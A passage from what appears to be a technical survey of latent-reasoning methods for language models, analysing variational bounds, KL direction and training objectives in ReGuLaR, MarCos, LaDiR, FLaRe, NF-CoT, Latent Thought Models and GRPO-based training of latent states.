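Equation 6 applies Jensen's inequality, with the question-conditioned distribution as the helper. With $q_\phi$ short for $q_\phi(z_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})$, it reads

$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(r \mid x, R_{<i}) &\ge \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\; p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_{k,<j})}{q_\phi(z_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})}\right] \\
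&= \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_{k,<j})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

This step uses neither part of the assumption, and it is valid for the second line of equation 5. The bound holds even if the helper has no access to the reasoning text, although the true posterior depends on that text. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VaME* that a helper with access to the input alone may loosen the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Their proof is for a model that samples latent states before it turns images, videos or documents into vectors for search.

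The errors in equation 5 also affect the bound. In the example with "21", the right-hand side is at most −4.6, however well the latent head predicts the next step from the question.

### From half a segment to the whole segment

Besides the answer term, the training objective (equation 7) contains one term for each segment, averaged over the earlier latent states:

$$
J_k = \sum_{r \in R_k} \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_k)\big).
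$$

Wang and colleagues replace the partial segment $R_{k,<j}$ with the whole segment $R_k$ because this covers the segment more fully and requires only a single KL calculation. These are good reasons to expect a useful training signal that takes little compute, but they don't show whether the result is still a bound on the next token's probability.

Part (ii) applies when the text-conditioned distribution uses the whole segment, but the distribution then depends on the token that the model is supposed to predict. Using only part of the segment avoids this, but then part (ii) doesn't apply.

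#### Recovering a segment from its own code

Jensen's inequality shows what the segment terms bound instead. For any helper $q_\phi$,

$$
J_k \;\le\; \log \int p_\gamma(z_k \mid R_k) \prod_{r \in R_k} p_\psi(r \mid z_k)\, dz_k.
$$

The right-hand side is the log-probability of recovering a segment's tokens from a noisy vector that the text-conditioned distribution produces from that same segment. The question doesn't appear in this term, and the log-probability can be high for every segment at once.

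Suppose the latent state has only two values, A and B, and two next steps are equally likely after the question. For the step that begins 21/7, the text-conditioned distribution puts probability 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B, and the decoder gives the step a probability of 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. For the step that begins 5/7, the roles of A and B are swapped. The question-conditioned distribution puts 0.5 on each value.

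The probability of recovering 21/7 from its own code is 0.892 (log −0.11), while the probability of predicting it from the question is 0.5 (log −0.69). The recovery probability of 5/7 is also 0.892. The two recovery probabilities sum to 1.78, so they can't be the probabilities of two alternative next steps. ReGuLaR's segment term is −2.82, which is the reconstruction part, −1.204, minus a KL divergence of 1.614.

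The usual arrangement for predicting one thing from another comes from *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015). Its conditional variational autoencoder predicts an output $y$, such as the missing part of an image, from an input $x$. In the paper's derivation, the helper has access to the output but the prior doesn't, so the ELBO bounds the log-probability of the output given the input, which is the quantity needed at inference. With the same numbers as before and the text-conditioned distribution as the helper, the reconstruction part is −0.127 and the KL divergence is 0.637, so the bound is −0.76. This is just below the true value of −0.69, while ReGuLaR's term is more than 2 below the true value.

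#### A looser bound on prediction

ReGuLaR's segment term does lie below the log-probability of predicting the segment from the question, but for a reason unrelated to Wang and colleagues' derivation. The reason can be seen in a variant that Sohn and colleagues also try, in which the helper is the input-only distribution itself. This removes the KL term, leaving the average log-probability of the output over latent vectors drawn from that distribution. This average is at most the log-probability of predicting the output from the input, by Jensen's inequality.

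ReGuLaR's reconstruction term has the same form. In the example it is −1.20, a valid lower bound on −0.69. Subtracting a KL divergence, which is never negative, keeps the bound valid but loosens it. The same argument covers the answer term. Equation 7 as a whole is therefore a lower bound on the log-probability of producing the answer and the reasoning tokens from the question, provided the reasoning is treated only as bags of tokens. Since the KL term does not improve this bound, it has to be justified by its effect on training.

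### Sampling one token per segment

As a shortcut, the training program uses one random token per segment, which gives the KL term more weight relative to reconstruction than it has in equation 7. The effect is largest for long segments. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compress a whole chain from GSM8K-Aug-NL into a single latent state. These chains average 49 tokens, so the KL term's relative weight is about 49 times what it is in equation 7.

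This weighting happens to match equation 6, which has one KL term per token, rather than equation 7, which has only one for all five tokens. The program therefore follows the per-token bound, except that it uses the whole segment instead of the partial one and divides each segment's total by its length.

Wu and colleagues analyze a similar mismatch in their system, where they average the answer loss over tokens and the KL term over latent states and vector entries. They calculate the relative weight that would restore the bound and find that it depends on answer length, so no fixed weight is right for answers of different lengths. In ReGuLaR, multiplying the sampled token's loss by the segment length would restore the weights of equation 7, but it would also make the loss noisier for long segments. Wang and colleagues don't test whether this change would help.

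### The direction of the KL term

In a variational bound, the variational distribution is always the first argument of the KL divergence. In ReGuLaR this distribution depends only on the question, whereas it usually also depends on the text or, in Zhou and colleagues' work on written reasoning, on an answer. ReGuLaR therefore swaps the arguments of the KL divergence as well as the names of prior and posterior. It minimises KL(question ‖ text), while the usual method minimises KL(text ‖ question).

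The order matters little when the question determines the next step, since both divergences are zero when the two distributions coincide. It matters when several steps are valid. Suppose two are equally likely and, in one entry of the vector, their text-conditioned distributions have means −2 and +2 and variance 1. The latent head outputs one mean $\mu$ and one spread $\sigma$ for both cases, because it has only the question to go on. Its average KL term in ReGuLaR is

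$$
\frac{\mu^2 + 4 + \sigma^2 - 1}{2} - \log \sigma,
$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. In the opposite direction, the average is

$$
\log \sigma + \frac{\mu^2 + 4 + 1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2},
$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 5$. The extra variance of 4 is the squared distance from the midpoint to each target.

A more flexible latent head wouldn't change ReGuLaR's result. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) recall that, out of all possible distributions, the one closest on average to a given set is the set's normalised geometric mean if the candidate comes first in the divergence, and its mixture if the candidate comes second. For the two targets here, the normalised geometric mean is again the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Part (ii) of Assumption 1 implies that a latent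 state whose segment is still unknown follows the mixture.

| | KL(question ‖ text), as in ReGuLaR | KL(text ‖ question), the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Best normal distribution | Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 5 |
| Average KL divergence left over | 2 | 0.80 |
| Best distribution of any shape | The same normal distribution | Equal mixture of the two targets |
| Average KL divergence left over | 2 | 0.63 |
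| Samples within 1 unit of a target mean | 31% | 48% (normal), 68% (mixture) |

When the latent head predicts the midpoint between the two targets, the remaining divergence in ReGuLaR's direction is an eighth of the squared distance between them. If it matched one step's target instead, the average divergence would be a quarter of the squared distance, or 4 in this example. For targets 10 units apart, the average divergence is 12.5 at the midpoint and 25 at either target.

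Only moving the targets closer together can reduce the penalty at the midpoint, and the trainable adapter can do that. ReGuLaR's KL term therefore favours similar codes for steps that are interchangeable after the same question. The usual KL direction creates much less of this pressure. An identity in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) implies that, for two equally likely targets and a flexible distribution, the remaining penalty is at most log 2, or 0.69, however far apart the targets are.

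#### Why ReGuLaR's KL term doesn't pick one step

Machine-learning texts often describe the direction of the divergence that ReGuLaR uses as mode-seeking, meaning that the fitted distribution settles on one peak of the target and ignores the others. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates this by fitting a single normal distribution to a mixture of two. The fitted distribution settles near one peak when it comes first in the divergence and spreads across both when it comes second.

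That comparison is with the mixture, which has both peaks. ReGuLaR compares its question-conditioned distribution with one target at a time, determined by the solution in the training example, and averages the penalties. For targets with means of −2 and +2, the divergence from the mixture is 0.63 for a distribution centred on one target and 0.94 for one centred on the midpoint, so centring on one target is better. The average of the separate divergences is 4 when the distribution is centred on one target and 2 when it is centred on the midpoint, so under ReGuLaR's penalty the midpoint is better.

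This complicates Wang and colleagues' explanation of why random sampling helps. They find that a deterministic version of ReGuLaR is less accurate and attribute this to "mean collapse", where a model with several valid next steps outputs their average. They argue that sampling lets the model produce sharp and distinct latent states. But ReGuLaR's KL term also pulls the predicted mean to the average of the valid steps, and it doesn't widen the spread to cover them. The reconstruction loss doesn't clearly favour committing to one step either, since a decoder given the midpoint between two steps can divide its probability among the tokens of both. If the trained model does sample distinct steps, the answer loss is the most likely cause. The measured gain from sampling may also have another explanation, such as the regularising effect of noise.

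#### Limits of the opposite direction

An experiment by Sohn and colleagues shows how much a helper with access to the output can matter. They gave models one quarter of a handwritten digit and had them predict the rest. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 99.8 for both a deterministic network and the variant that samples its latent variable from the input alone during training, and 68.4 for the full conditional variational autoencoder. Randomness alone thus did not improve how well the models captured the range of possible digits. The input-only variant has no KL term, so it isn't a direct test of ReGuLaR. It was also the most accurate of their methods on a different task, outlining birds in photographs.

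The usual direction also has problems. Sohn and colleagues note that their model learns to reconstruct an output it has already been given, which is easier than the prediction it must make later. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) adds that a better posterior doesn't guarantee a better prior. The KL term discourages the posterior from using reasoning that is unlikely under the prior, but it can't ensure that the posterior covers all the reasoning that is likely under the prior. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this direction for latent reasoning in *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, and need an extra loss to stop the text-conditioned distribution from passing the solution through.

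### Effects on training and on interpretation

Some of the gaps don't affect the trained model. In the derivation, the first token ignores the question, but the program doesn't compute a distribution for a partly read segment, so this flaw doesn't carry over to the program. The gradients are the same whether equation 7 bounds prediction or recovery, so that distinction doesn't affect training either.

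If the adapter moves its targets closer to the latent states and nothing else changes, the objective improves, but the model behaves exactly as before at inference. A better value therefore doesn't show that the model has become more likely to produce the written solution, and researchers can't treat the value as a probability and use it to rank sampled sequences of latent states as they rank written chains. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proof gives a variational interpretation of two of their loss terms, and they don't treat the complete objective as a standard ELBO.

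One can get a sound estimate of the probability of a correct answer without any of the independence assumptions, by drawing many sequences of latent states from the question-conditioned distribution and averaging the probability that the model gives the correct answer after each. Sohn and colleagues do the equivalent with 10,000 samples per image.

Other gaps do affect what the model learns. The reconstruction loss ignores token order, so any information about order has to come from the image-based target or the answer loss. The direction of the KL term pulls the question-conditioned distribution to a point between valid alternatives, and the missing factor for segment length strengthens that pull for long segments. These effects come from the loss itself, so a better derivation of the same loss wouldn't remove them.

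A correct bound also wouldn't show whether the model uses its latent states. The answer term conditions on both the question and $Z$, so the model can make this term high by answering from the question alone. *CALR* (2026) makes this argument about latent-reasoning objectives in general. Even when a second loss ties the latent states to the written reasoning, the model can satisfy that loss and the answer loss separately, because the latent states can encode the solution without the answer depending on them.

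## Learning the distribution of latent states from encoded reasoning text

In ReGuLaR, the latent states used in training come from the question-conditioned distribution, and the written reasoning only supplies a target for them. In several other systems, an encoder instead turns the written reasoning into a code, the language model learns to continue from that code, and a second distribution is trained to produce similar codes from the question alone. At inference, the second distribution replaces the encoder.

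This arrangement makes answering easy in training and moves the difficulty to the second distribution. For the spoons problem, an encoder can store both equations in its code, including the 15. The second distribution then has to solve the problem to produce that code from the question. A code that stores less is easier to predict but leaves more work for the rest of the model. The systems differ in what the code can store and how flexible the second distribution is.

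### A random control vector for each step

MarCos, by Liu and colleagues, is a conditional hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of observations from a sequence of hidden states, where each state depends only on the previous one and each observation depends only on the current state. In MarCos, the hidden states are the model's thoughts and the observations are the sentences of the written solution. The model is conditional because every step also depends on the question.

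MarCos has separate networks for understanding, thinking and speaking, each with about 500 million parameters. The understanding network turns the question into feature vectors. The thinking network updates the hidden state, which consists of 110 vectors, and the speaking network turns 100 of those vectors into a sentence. With $h_k$ for the hidden state after step $k$ and $w_k$ for a random control vector, one step is

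$$
\begin{aligned}
w_k &\sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_k^2)\big), \qquad (\mu_k, \sigma_k) = g(h_{k-1}, x), \\
h_k &= \mathrm{Think}(h_{k-1}, x, w_k), \\
R_k &\sim p(R_k \mid h_k).
\end{aligned}
$$

The predictor $g$, a small two-layer network, defines the question-conditioned distribution. Once the control vector $w_k$ is known, the next thought is fixed, so all the randomness in thinking comes from $w_k$. Because the thinking network is nonlinear, a normally distributed $w_k$ can produce a distribution over thoughts with several peaks. After the spoons question, for example, a positive value in one entry of $w_k$ might lead to the price of a single spoon and a negative value to the fraction 5/7. ReGuLaR has no such network between its normal distribution and the latent state.

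In the hidden Markov structure, earlier thoughts affect the next one only through the current hidden state, and the sentences are independent of one another given the thoughts. If the speaking network miswrites the first step as 21/7 = 4, the second thought doesn't change, because no sentence feeds back into thinking. The speaking network can therefore write all the sentences in parallel, or only the last one. Within a sentence it writes token by token, so, unlike ReGuLaR's decoder, it can learn the order of the tokens.

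Liu and colleagues test the first assumption with a copying task. The model produces five random numbers at every step and at the last step must copy the numbers from one earlier step. It succeeds 88% of the time with 16 steps and 9% with 32, compared with 93% and 0% for written reasoning. The hidden state can thus carry information across 15 steps but loses most of it over longer stretches. Written reasoning does no better over those stretches, which supports their conclusion that the Markov assumption creates no bottleneck relative to written reasoning.

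#### Inferring the control vector from the sentence

In training, another 500-million-parameter network reads the true sentence $R_k$ and outputs a mean and a spread for $w_k$. This is the text-conditioned distribution $f(w_k \mid R_k)$. The bound for one step is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\log p(R_k \mid h_{k-1}, x, w_k)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(f(w_k \mid R_k)\,\|\,g(w_k \mid h_{k-1}, x)\big).
$$

Here the KL term has the usual order, with the text-conditioned distribution first. If one computes each hidden state from the sampled control vectors before it, the average sum over all steps is a lower bound on the log-probability of the written solution given the question. The encoder reads only the sentence, not the question, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

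The encoder could copy the whole equation 21/7 = 3 into $w_1$. The speaking network would then reproduce it with low reconstruction loss, but the thinking network would have learned nothing about division. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the absolute values in $w_k$. They want $w_k$ to hold only information that can't be inferred from the context, such as the choice between 21/7 and 5/7, and the thinking network to compute the result. After every batch, training raises or lowers the penalty's weight by 1% to keep the control vectors near a chosen level of sparsity.

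MarCos trains in two phases because tuning both distributions at once can make them collapse. The first phase trains everything except $g$ on the reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty. The second trains only $g$, on the KL term. Neither loss in the first phase encourages randomness, since a less noisy control vector makes reconstruction easier and the expected absolute value of an entry is smallest when its spread is zero. The KL term would penalise a very narrow text-conditioned distribution, but it is used only after the encoder is fixed. Training therefore never maximises the full bound, although one could still compute it for the finished model. The sparsity penalty also measures only the size of entries, and a small entry with little noise can still carry a lot of information to the thinking network.

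In a synthetic task, the control vector separates choice from calculation. The model starts with ten digits and at each step adds one random digit to all of them. Each possible value of the added digit came to activate its own entry of $w_k$, whatever the other numbers were. When Liu and colleagues changed the entry by hand, the current step and all later ones changed to match, without error. On school arithmetic, much of what $w_k$ encodes is phrasing. Raising four correlated entries made solutions 45% longer with little effect on accuracy, and changing another entry switched 20/100 to 0.20. But some groups of entries affected the reasoning itself, making the model complete two steps in one.

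At inference, MarCos reads the question, takes three thinking steps with control vectors drawn from $g$, and writes the answer. Liu and colleagues fix the number of steps at three to simplify the prototype, and merge longer solutions into three parts. When they start from pretrained Qwen or Llama weights, they remove the random input $w_k$ because those weights weren't made for it. Those versions are deterministic, so their results don't test the variational part of the design.

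### Turning noise into codes with flow matching

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaDiR*, train the encoder first and the question-conditioned distribution afterwards. LaDiR, short for Latent Diffusion Reasoner, splits the written solution into sentences and encodes each as a block of several vectors. The encoder is a fine-tuned language model that outputs a normal distribution over the block $Z_k$. A frozen copy of the pretrained model then has to reproduce the sentence from the block alone. The loss for one sentence is

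$$
\mathbb{E}_{q(Z_k \mid R_k)}\big[-\log p(R_k \mid Z_k)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z_k \mid R_k)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).
$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is a negative ELBO on the log-probability of the sentence by itself, not conditioned on the question. The independence assumption resembles the first part of ReGuLaR's, since a sentence depends on the question and the other sentences only through its own block. But LaDiR's decoder also reads the earlier tokens of the sentence, so word order isn't lost.

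During training, Kang and colleagues also replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones and add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the block it outputs. The decoder must still produce the correct sentence, so it learns to work with codes that are only roughly right. This is useful because generated codes will rarely match an encoded sentence exactly.

The second distribution uses flow matching, a form of diffusion model. It starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a code. For a code $z$ and a noise vector $\epsilon$, training picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and a point on the straight line between them, and a network learns to predict the direction from noise to code:

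$$
z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_t, t, x) - (z - \epsilon) \big\|^2.
$$

(Kang and colleagues count time in the opposite direction.) To generate a code, the program draws random noise, then repeatedly uses the network to compute a direction and takes a step in that direction.

Taking repeated steps avoids the problem that ReGuLaR has with several valid next steps, even though a network trained on squared error predicts averages. Suppose codes are single numbers and, after the spoons question, +2 stands for a solution that begins with 21/7 and −2 for one that begins with 5/7, with equal probability. Starting from a noise value of 0.5, an ideal network first moves towards the midpoint, 0, because both codes are still equally likely. As $t$ grows, a positive position becomes stronger evidence for +2, and the predicted direction turns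 towards it. A single step ends at 0, two steps end at 1.52, and four end at 2.00. From a noise value of −0.5, four steps end at −2.00. With enough steps, the network can therefore sample either solution rather than a point between them.

LaDiR generates its blocks in order, and each block depends on the question and the blocks before it. The vectors within a block all attend to one another. After each block, a small classifier determines whether another block or the answer follows. Training adds an answer loss and a loss for this classifier to the flow-matching loss.

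In the first stage of this training, the model sees the encoder's blocks for all earlier sentences. At inference it must rely on blocks it has generated, so in the second stage it generates them from noise in 10 denoising steps, and the answer loss is backpropagated through those steps. The number of blocks and the flow-matching targets still come from the written solution. If the first generated block uses 5/7 where the written solution uses 21/7, the target for the second block no longer fits the first.

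To get more varied solutions, Kang and colleagues can increase the initial noise and push the codes in a batch apart during the early denoising steps. This changes the distribution the model samples from, so the share of samples that follow a given route no longer estimates the probability the trained model assigns to that route.

### One code for the whole chain

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) also combines an encoder with flow matching, but its system, FLaRe (Flow-based Latent Reasoning), puts the entire written chain into one code. The code has eight slots of 512 numbers each, and no slot belongs to a particular step. The encoder, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, reads the chain followed by eight special tokens, whose hidden states give the mean and spread of the code. From these eight slots, the decoder reproduces 98.7%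 of the GSM8K test chains exactly.

FLaRe's decoder, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, learns to write two versions of the solution. Let $r$ be the chain as bare equations and $r'$ the same chain in English. The loss is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid r)}\big[-\log p(r \mid z) - \log p(r' \mid z, x)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).
$$

The decoder writes the equations from the code alone, so the code must contain the information for every step. To write the English version, the decoder also reads the question, which supplies details such as the spoons and the dollars. The loss would be the negative of an ELBO on the log-probability of both versions if $\beta$ were 1, but Ouali and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.00001, which gives the KL term almost no weight, so the bound no longer holds. The model behind the ELBO assumes that the equations depend on the question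 only through the code, and that the English version depends on the equations only through the code and the question.

Ouali and colleagues instead keep the codes smooth by corrupting the encoder's input and the codes themselves. As in LaDiR, they replace 30% of the input with random tokens. They also mix noise into half of the codes, so that it makes up 51% of the variance in those codes, and use dropout to remove parts of the code at random. They report that exact reconstruction is a poor guide to how well the flow can generate a code, because the flow must generate every detail the code stores.

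#### Training the flow and the answer together

Training then freezes the encoder. The flow's targets are the means of the text-conditioned distribution, rescaled to a common size, and the spreads are discarded. Each written chain becomes a single point, so all the randomness at inference comes from the initial noise. Most questions in GSM8K-Aug have only one chain, and for these a perfect flow would send every noise draw to the same code. Ouali and colleagues therefore add 216,000 alternative solutions written by a larger language model.

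One language model, initially Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in the main experiments, both denoises the code and writes the answer. With $\bar z$ for the rescaled target and $a$ for the answer, its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_t, t, x) - (\bar z - \epsilon) \big\|^2 - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z_{\text{ans}}).
$$

Most training times $t$ are close to pure noise, with a median of 0.12 and 95% of draws below 0.34. At these times the network has to work out the solution from the question, whereas closer to the clean code it would mostly learn to make small corrections.

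The code $z_{\text{ans}}$ that the model reads for the answer is deliberately imperfect. Half the time it is the encoder's code mixed with up to 30% noise. Otherwise it is the model's own guess of the final code, made in one step from $z_t$. In the example with codes at +2 and −2, such a guess from pure noise is 0, which belongs to neither solution. The answer loss doesn't update the flow through these guesses, because Ouali and colleagues found that such updates conflict with the flow loss.

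At inference, the model takes 20 steps from noise to code and then writes the answer. It uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the question. At each step, the network predicts one direction with the question and one without it, and the program adds 4 times the difference to the direction without the question. If an entry is 1.0 without the question and 1.5 with it, the guided value is 3.0. Guidance improves many diffusion models, but the codes it produces aren't draws from the conditional distribution that the flow loss fits.

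Ouali and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. In the direct reading, the model answers from the question and the code it generated, as it would in use. In the decoded reading, the frozen decoder writes the code out as equations without seeing the question, and a program takes the last number as the answer. Only the direct reading is comparable to the accuracy of other latent methods, because decoding can repair a slightly wrong code and brings back the written chain that latent reasoning is meant to avoid. The decoded reading measures whether the code contains a solution. After the training described so far, decoded accuracy on GSM8K was six points higher than direct accuracy, so the model often failed to use a solution that was present in its code.

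#### A second stage on the model's own codes

The second stage addresses this gap with 100,000 new questions that come with answers but no written reasoning. It repeats the following cycle 100 times:

1. The model generates eight codes for each of 1,024 questions.
2. The frozen decoder writes each code out as equations. A program keeps the chains that end in the correct answer and removes duplicates.
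3. The encoder turns the remaining chains back into clean codes, which become new targets for the flow.
4. The model makes 16 updates. Each combines the flow loss on new codes, the flow loss on data from the first stage at a quarter of the total flow weight, and an answer loss on a freshly generated code.

For the last of these losses, the model starts from noise and takes ten guided steps. The gradient flows back through all ten, so training can change both the code and how the model uses it. Like ReGuLaR's answer term, the average log-probability in this loss is a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct answer, here under the ten-step procedure. This bound needs no encoder or KL term.

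The second step checks only the final number, so a chain with a wrong step and a correct answer can become a target. The eight codes per question may also lack variety. In a pilot on 10,000 training questions, 16 independent noise draws produced a median of one distinct chain per question. Ouali and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the draws so that they sum to zero while each still follows a standard normal distribution. This raised the median to two.

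### Codes with an exact likelihood

Flow matching yields samples, but it offers no simple way to calculate the probability of a given code. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu et al., 2026) replaces it with a model that makes this calculation simple. The paper's system, NF-CoT, starts from a similar encoder, trained beforehand and then frozen. The mean of the encoder's text-conditioned distribution gives 64 vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_{64}$, for a whole written chain.

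An invertible network $F$ converts these vectors into another sequence of 64, $u = F(e; x)$. No information is lost, because $F$ can be run backwards. The language model then treats the new vectors like words and predicts them from left to right, with a normal distribution for each. The log-density of the original code is

$$
\log p(e \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \log \mathcal{N}\big(u_i;\, \mu_i, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i^2)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial F(e; x)}{\partial e} \right|,
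$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ depend on the question and on $u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}$. The determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing. For instance, let $u = e/2$ be a single number with a standard normal distribution. At $e = 1$, the density of $u$ is 0.352. Halving the scale packs the same probability into half the width, so the density of $e$ is half as large, 0.176. The layers of $F$ change each vector using only those before it in the order they process, which reduces the determinant to a product of simple scale factors.

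The distribution over $u_i$ has the same form as ReGuLaR's question-conditioned distribution, with independent noise in each entry, but NF-CoT fits the spread by maximum likelihood, whereas ReGuLaR pulls it towards 1. The spread can therefore grow where the training data contain several continuations, and $F$ can learn a space in which normal distributions describe the codes well. Tu and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the encoder's vectors before calculating the density. Without this noise, a model could raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating all its probability around a single training code.

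NF-CoT needs no lower bound at this stage because it treats the code as observed data. Its loss is a weighted sum of the negative log-density of the code and the negative log-probability of the answer given the question and $u$. The main experiments weight the two terms equally, which makes the loss the exact joint negative log-density of the code and the answer. Computing the probability of the answer alone still requires averaging over all codes. The density of one code also isn't the probability of a written chain, since many nearby codes can decode to the same text. Tu and colleagues caution that a likely code isn't necessarily correct. The exact density is still useful for reinforcement learning, which uses the probability of each sampled action.

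Training first adapts the new components to a frozen language model and then updates both together. At inference, NF-CoT skips the encoder and $F$. It draws 64 vectors one after another, each in its own pass through the language model, and then writes the answer in the same sequence. The number of vectors is the same for every problem, regardless of difficulty.

Tu and colleagues decoded some of the sampled codes for a programming problem about a variant of the Fibonacci sequence. One decoded text proposed three running variables, another a list and another a cache, and each corresponding program used the proposed method. All three programs were correct, although the decoded texts described the ordinary Fibonacci sequence. The examples suggest that different sampled codes can lead to different strategies, but Tu and colleagues don't regard the decoded text as a faithful explanation of the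 model's reasoning.

### Fitting the posterior to each input

*Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses no encoder. Its model draws latent vectors $z$ from a standard normal distribution, and every layer of a text decoder attends to them. The decoder can attend to only the previous 256 tokens, so information from further back has to pass through $z$.

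Each training text has its own mean and spread for $z$. An optimiser adjusts them for 16 steps to raise the ELBO for that text, and then the decoder's parameters change by a much smaller amount. Kong and colleagues also tried a shared encoder, but it led to severe posterior collapse. They suggest that an encoder with a fixed number of parameters is more likely to minimise only the KL term, which is easier.

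The same optimisation runs at inference. The model treats the question as the beginning of a text, fits a distribution over $z$ to it, draws $z$ and writes the continuation. This avoids training a second network to imitate an encoder, but every input requires 16 forward and backward passes. Training and inference still differ, because the optimiser fits $z$ to the complete text, including the solution, during training but only to the question at inference.

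A follow-up, *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), applies this method to school arithmetic. It adds a network that maps the initial noise $z_0$ to the latent vectors, and shortens the decoder's view to 64 tokens. At inference the model writes a solution, refits $z_0$ to the question and that solution, and writes another. It repeats this up to 30 times and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood. The model still writes out its reasoning each time, so the latent vectors guide explicit chain-of-thought rather than replace it.

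Kong and colleagues show that alternating between the two updates never lowers an ELBO if each update improves or preserves it. But their program replaces the distribution over solutions with a single random sample, and a new sample can lower the bound. A higher bound also doesn't imply a correct solution. If the model writes 21/7 = 4, refitting looks for latent vectors that make this equation more likely. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood is only a proxy for correctness and that it works best with high-quality training solutions. Thirty rounds raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 points over a single round, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of refitting from that of choosing among 30 solutions.

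### The designs side by side

| | Text-conditioned distribution | Question-conditioned distribution | Main independence assumption | At inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarCos | Normal control vector, from one sentence | Normal control vector, from the question and the current thought | Earlier thoughts matter only through the current one | Three thinking steps, then the answer |
| LaDiR | Normal block of vectors, from one sentence | Flow from noise to a block, given the question and earlier blocks | A sentence depends on the rest of the problem only through its block | One denoised block per step until the classifier stops, then the answer |
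| FLaRe | Normal code for the whole chain; only its mean is a target | Flow from noise to a code, given the question | The equations depend on the question only through the code | 20 denoising steps, then the answer |
| NF-CoT | Mean code for the whole chain, with added noise | Normal distribution for each vector, given the question and earlier vectors | Entries of a vector are independent given the question and earlier vectors | 64 draws, then the answer |
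| Latent Thought Models | Normal, fitted to each complete text | Normal, fitted to the question | Text outside the decoder's view matters only through the latent vectors | 16 optimisation steps, then written text; repeated up to 30 times in the 2026 version |

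## Learning the distribution of latent states from answer rewards

In the systems covered so far, written solutions largely determine what the latent states contain. Reinforcement learning needs only questions, correct answers and a program that checks the model's answers. The model samples several chains of latent states for each question, and training makes the chains that led to a correct answer more likely.

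Most researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training written reasoning. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for one question, and output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage compares this reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

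If two of four answers are correct, the correct outputs have an advantage of 1 and the others have −1. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative one. To keep updates small, the training objective stops favoring further change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

### Why a latent state needs a probability

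A deterministic latent state has no probability for training to raise or lower. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) adds that if the model also picks its answer tokens with little randomness, all the answers match and every advantage is zero.

Sampling the answer tokens more freely restores some variety, and the training signal can then reach the latent states indirectly, through the probabilities of the answer tokens. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) trained a Coconut-style model this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*. They left the latent steps out of the GRPO loss and found no measurable gain. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) also limits the probability ratio to text tokens, because recurrent hidden states have no usable density. Jung instead switches off a random part of the network for each run and keeps it off for the whole latent chain. This raised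 Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 27.3% to 29.0%.

A normal distribution over the latent state gives GRPO a density to work with. For one entry of the vector,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a Gaussian with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a sampled value of 0.28 makes the derivative of the log-density with respect to the mean −12. A positive advantage therefore moves the mean down towards 0.28, and a negative one moves it up. The method doesn't need a derivative of the reward, so it can use a right-or-wrong check, which has none.

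*Monet* (2025), a system for reasoning about images, applies this density to existing latent vectors by treating each as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the model's current output. The density's derivative is zero when a vector equals its own mean, so the model also needs actual noise to learn which direction is better.

### CoLaR's compressed embeddings and rewards

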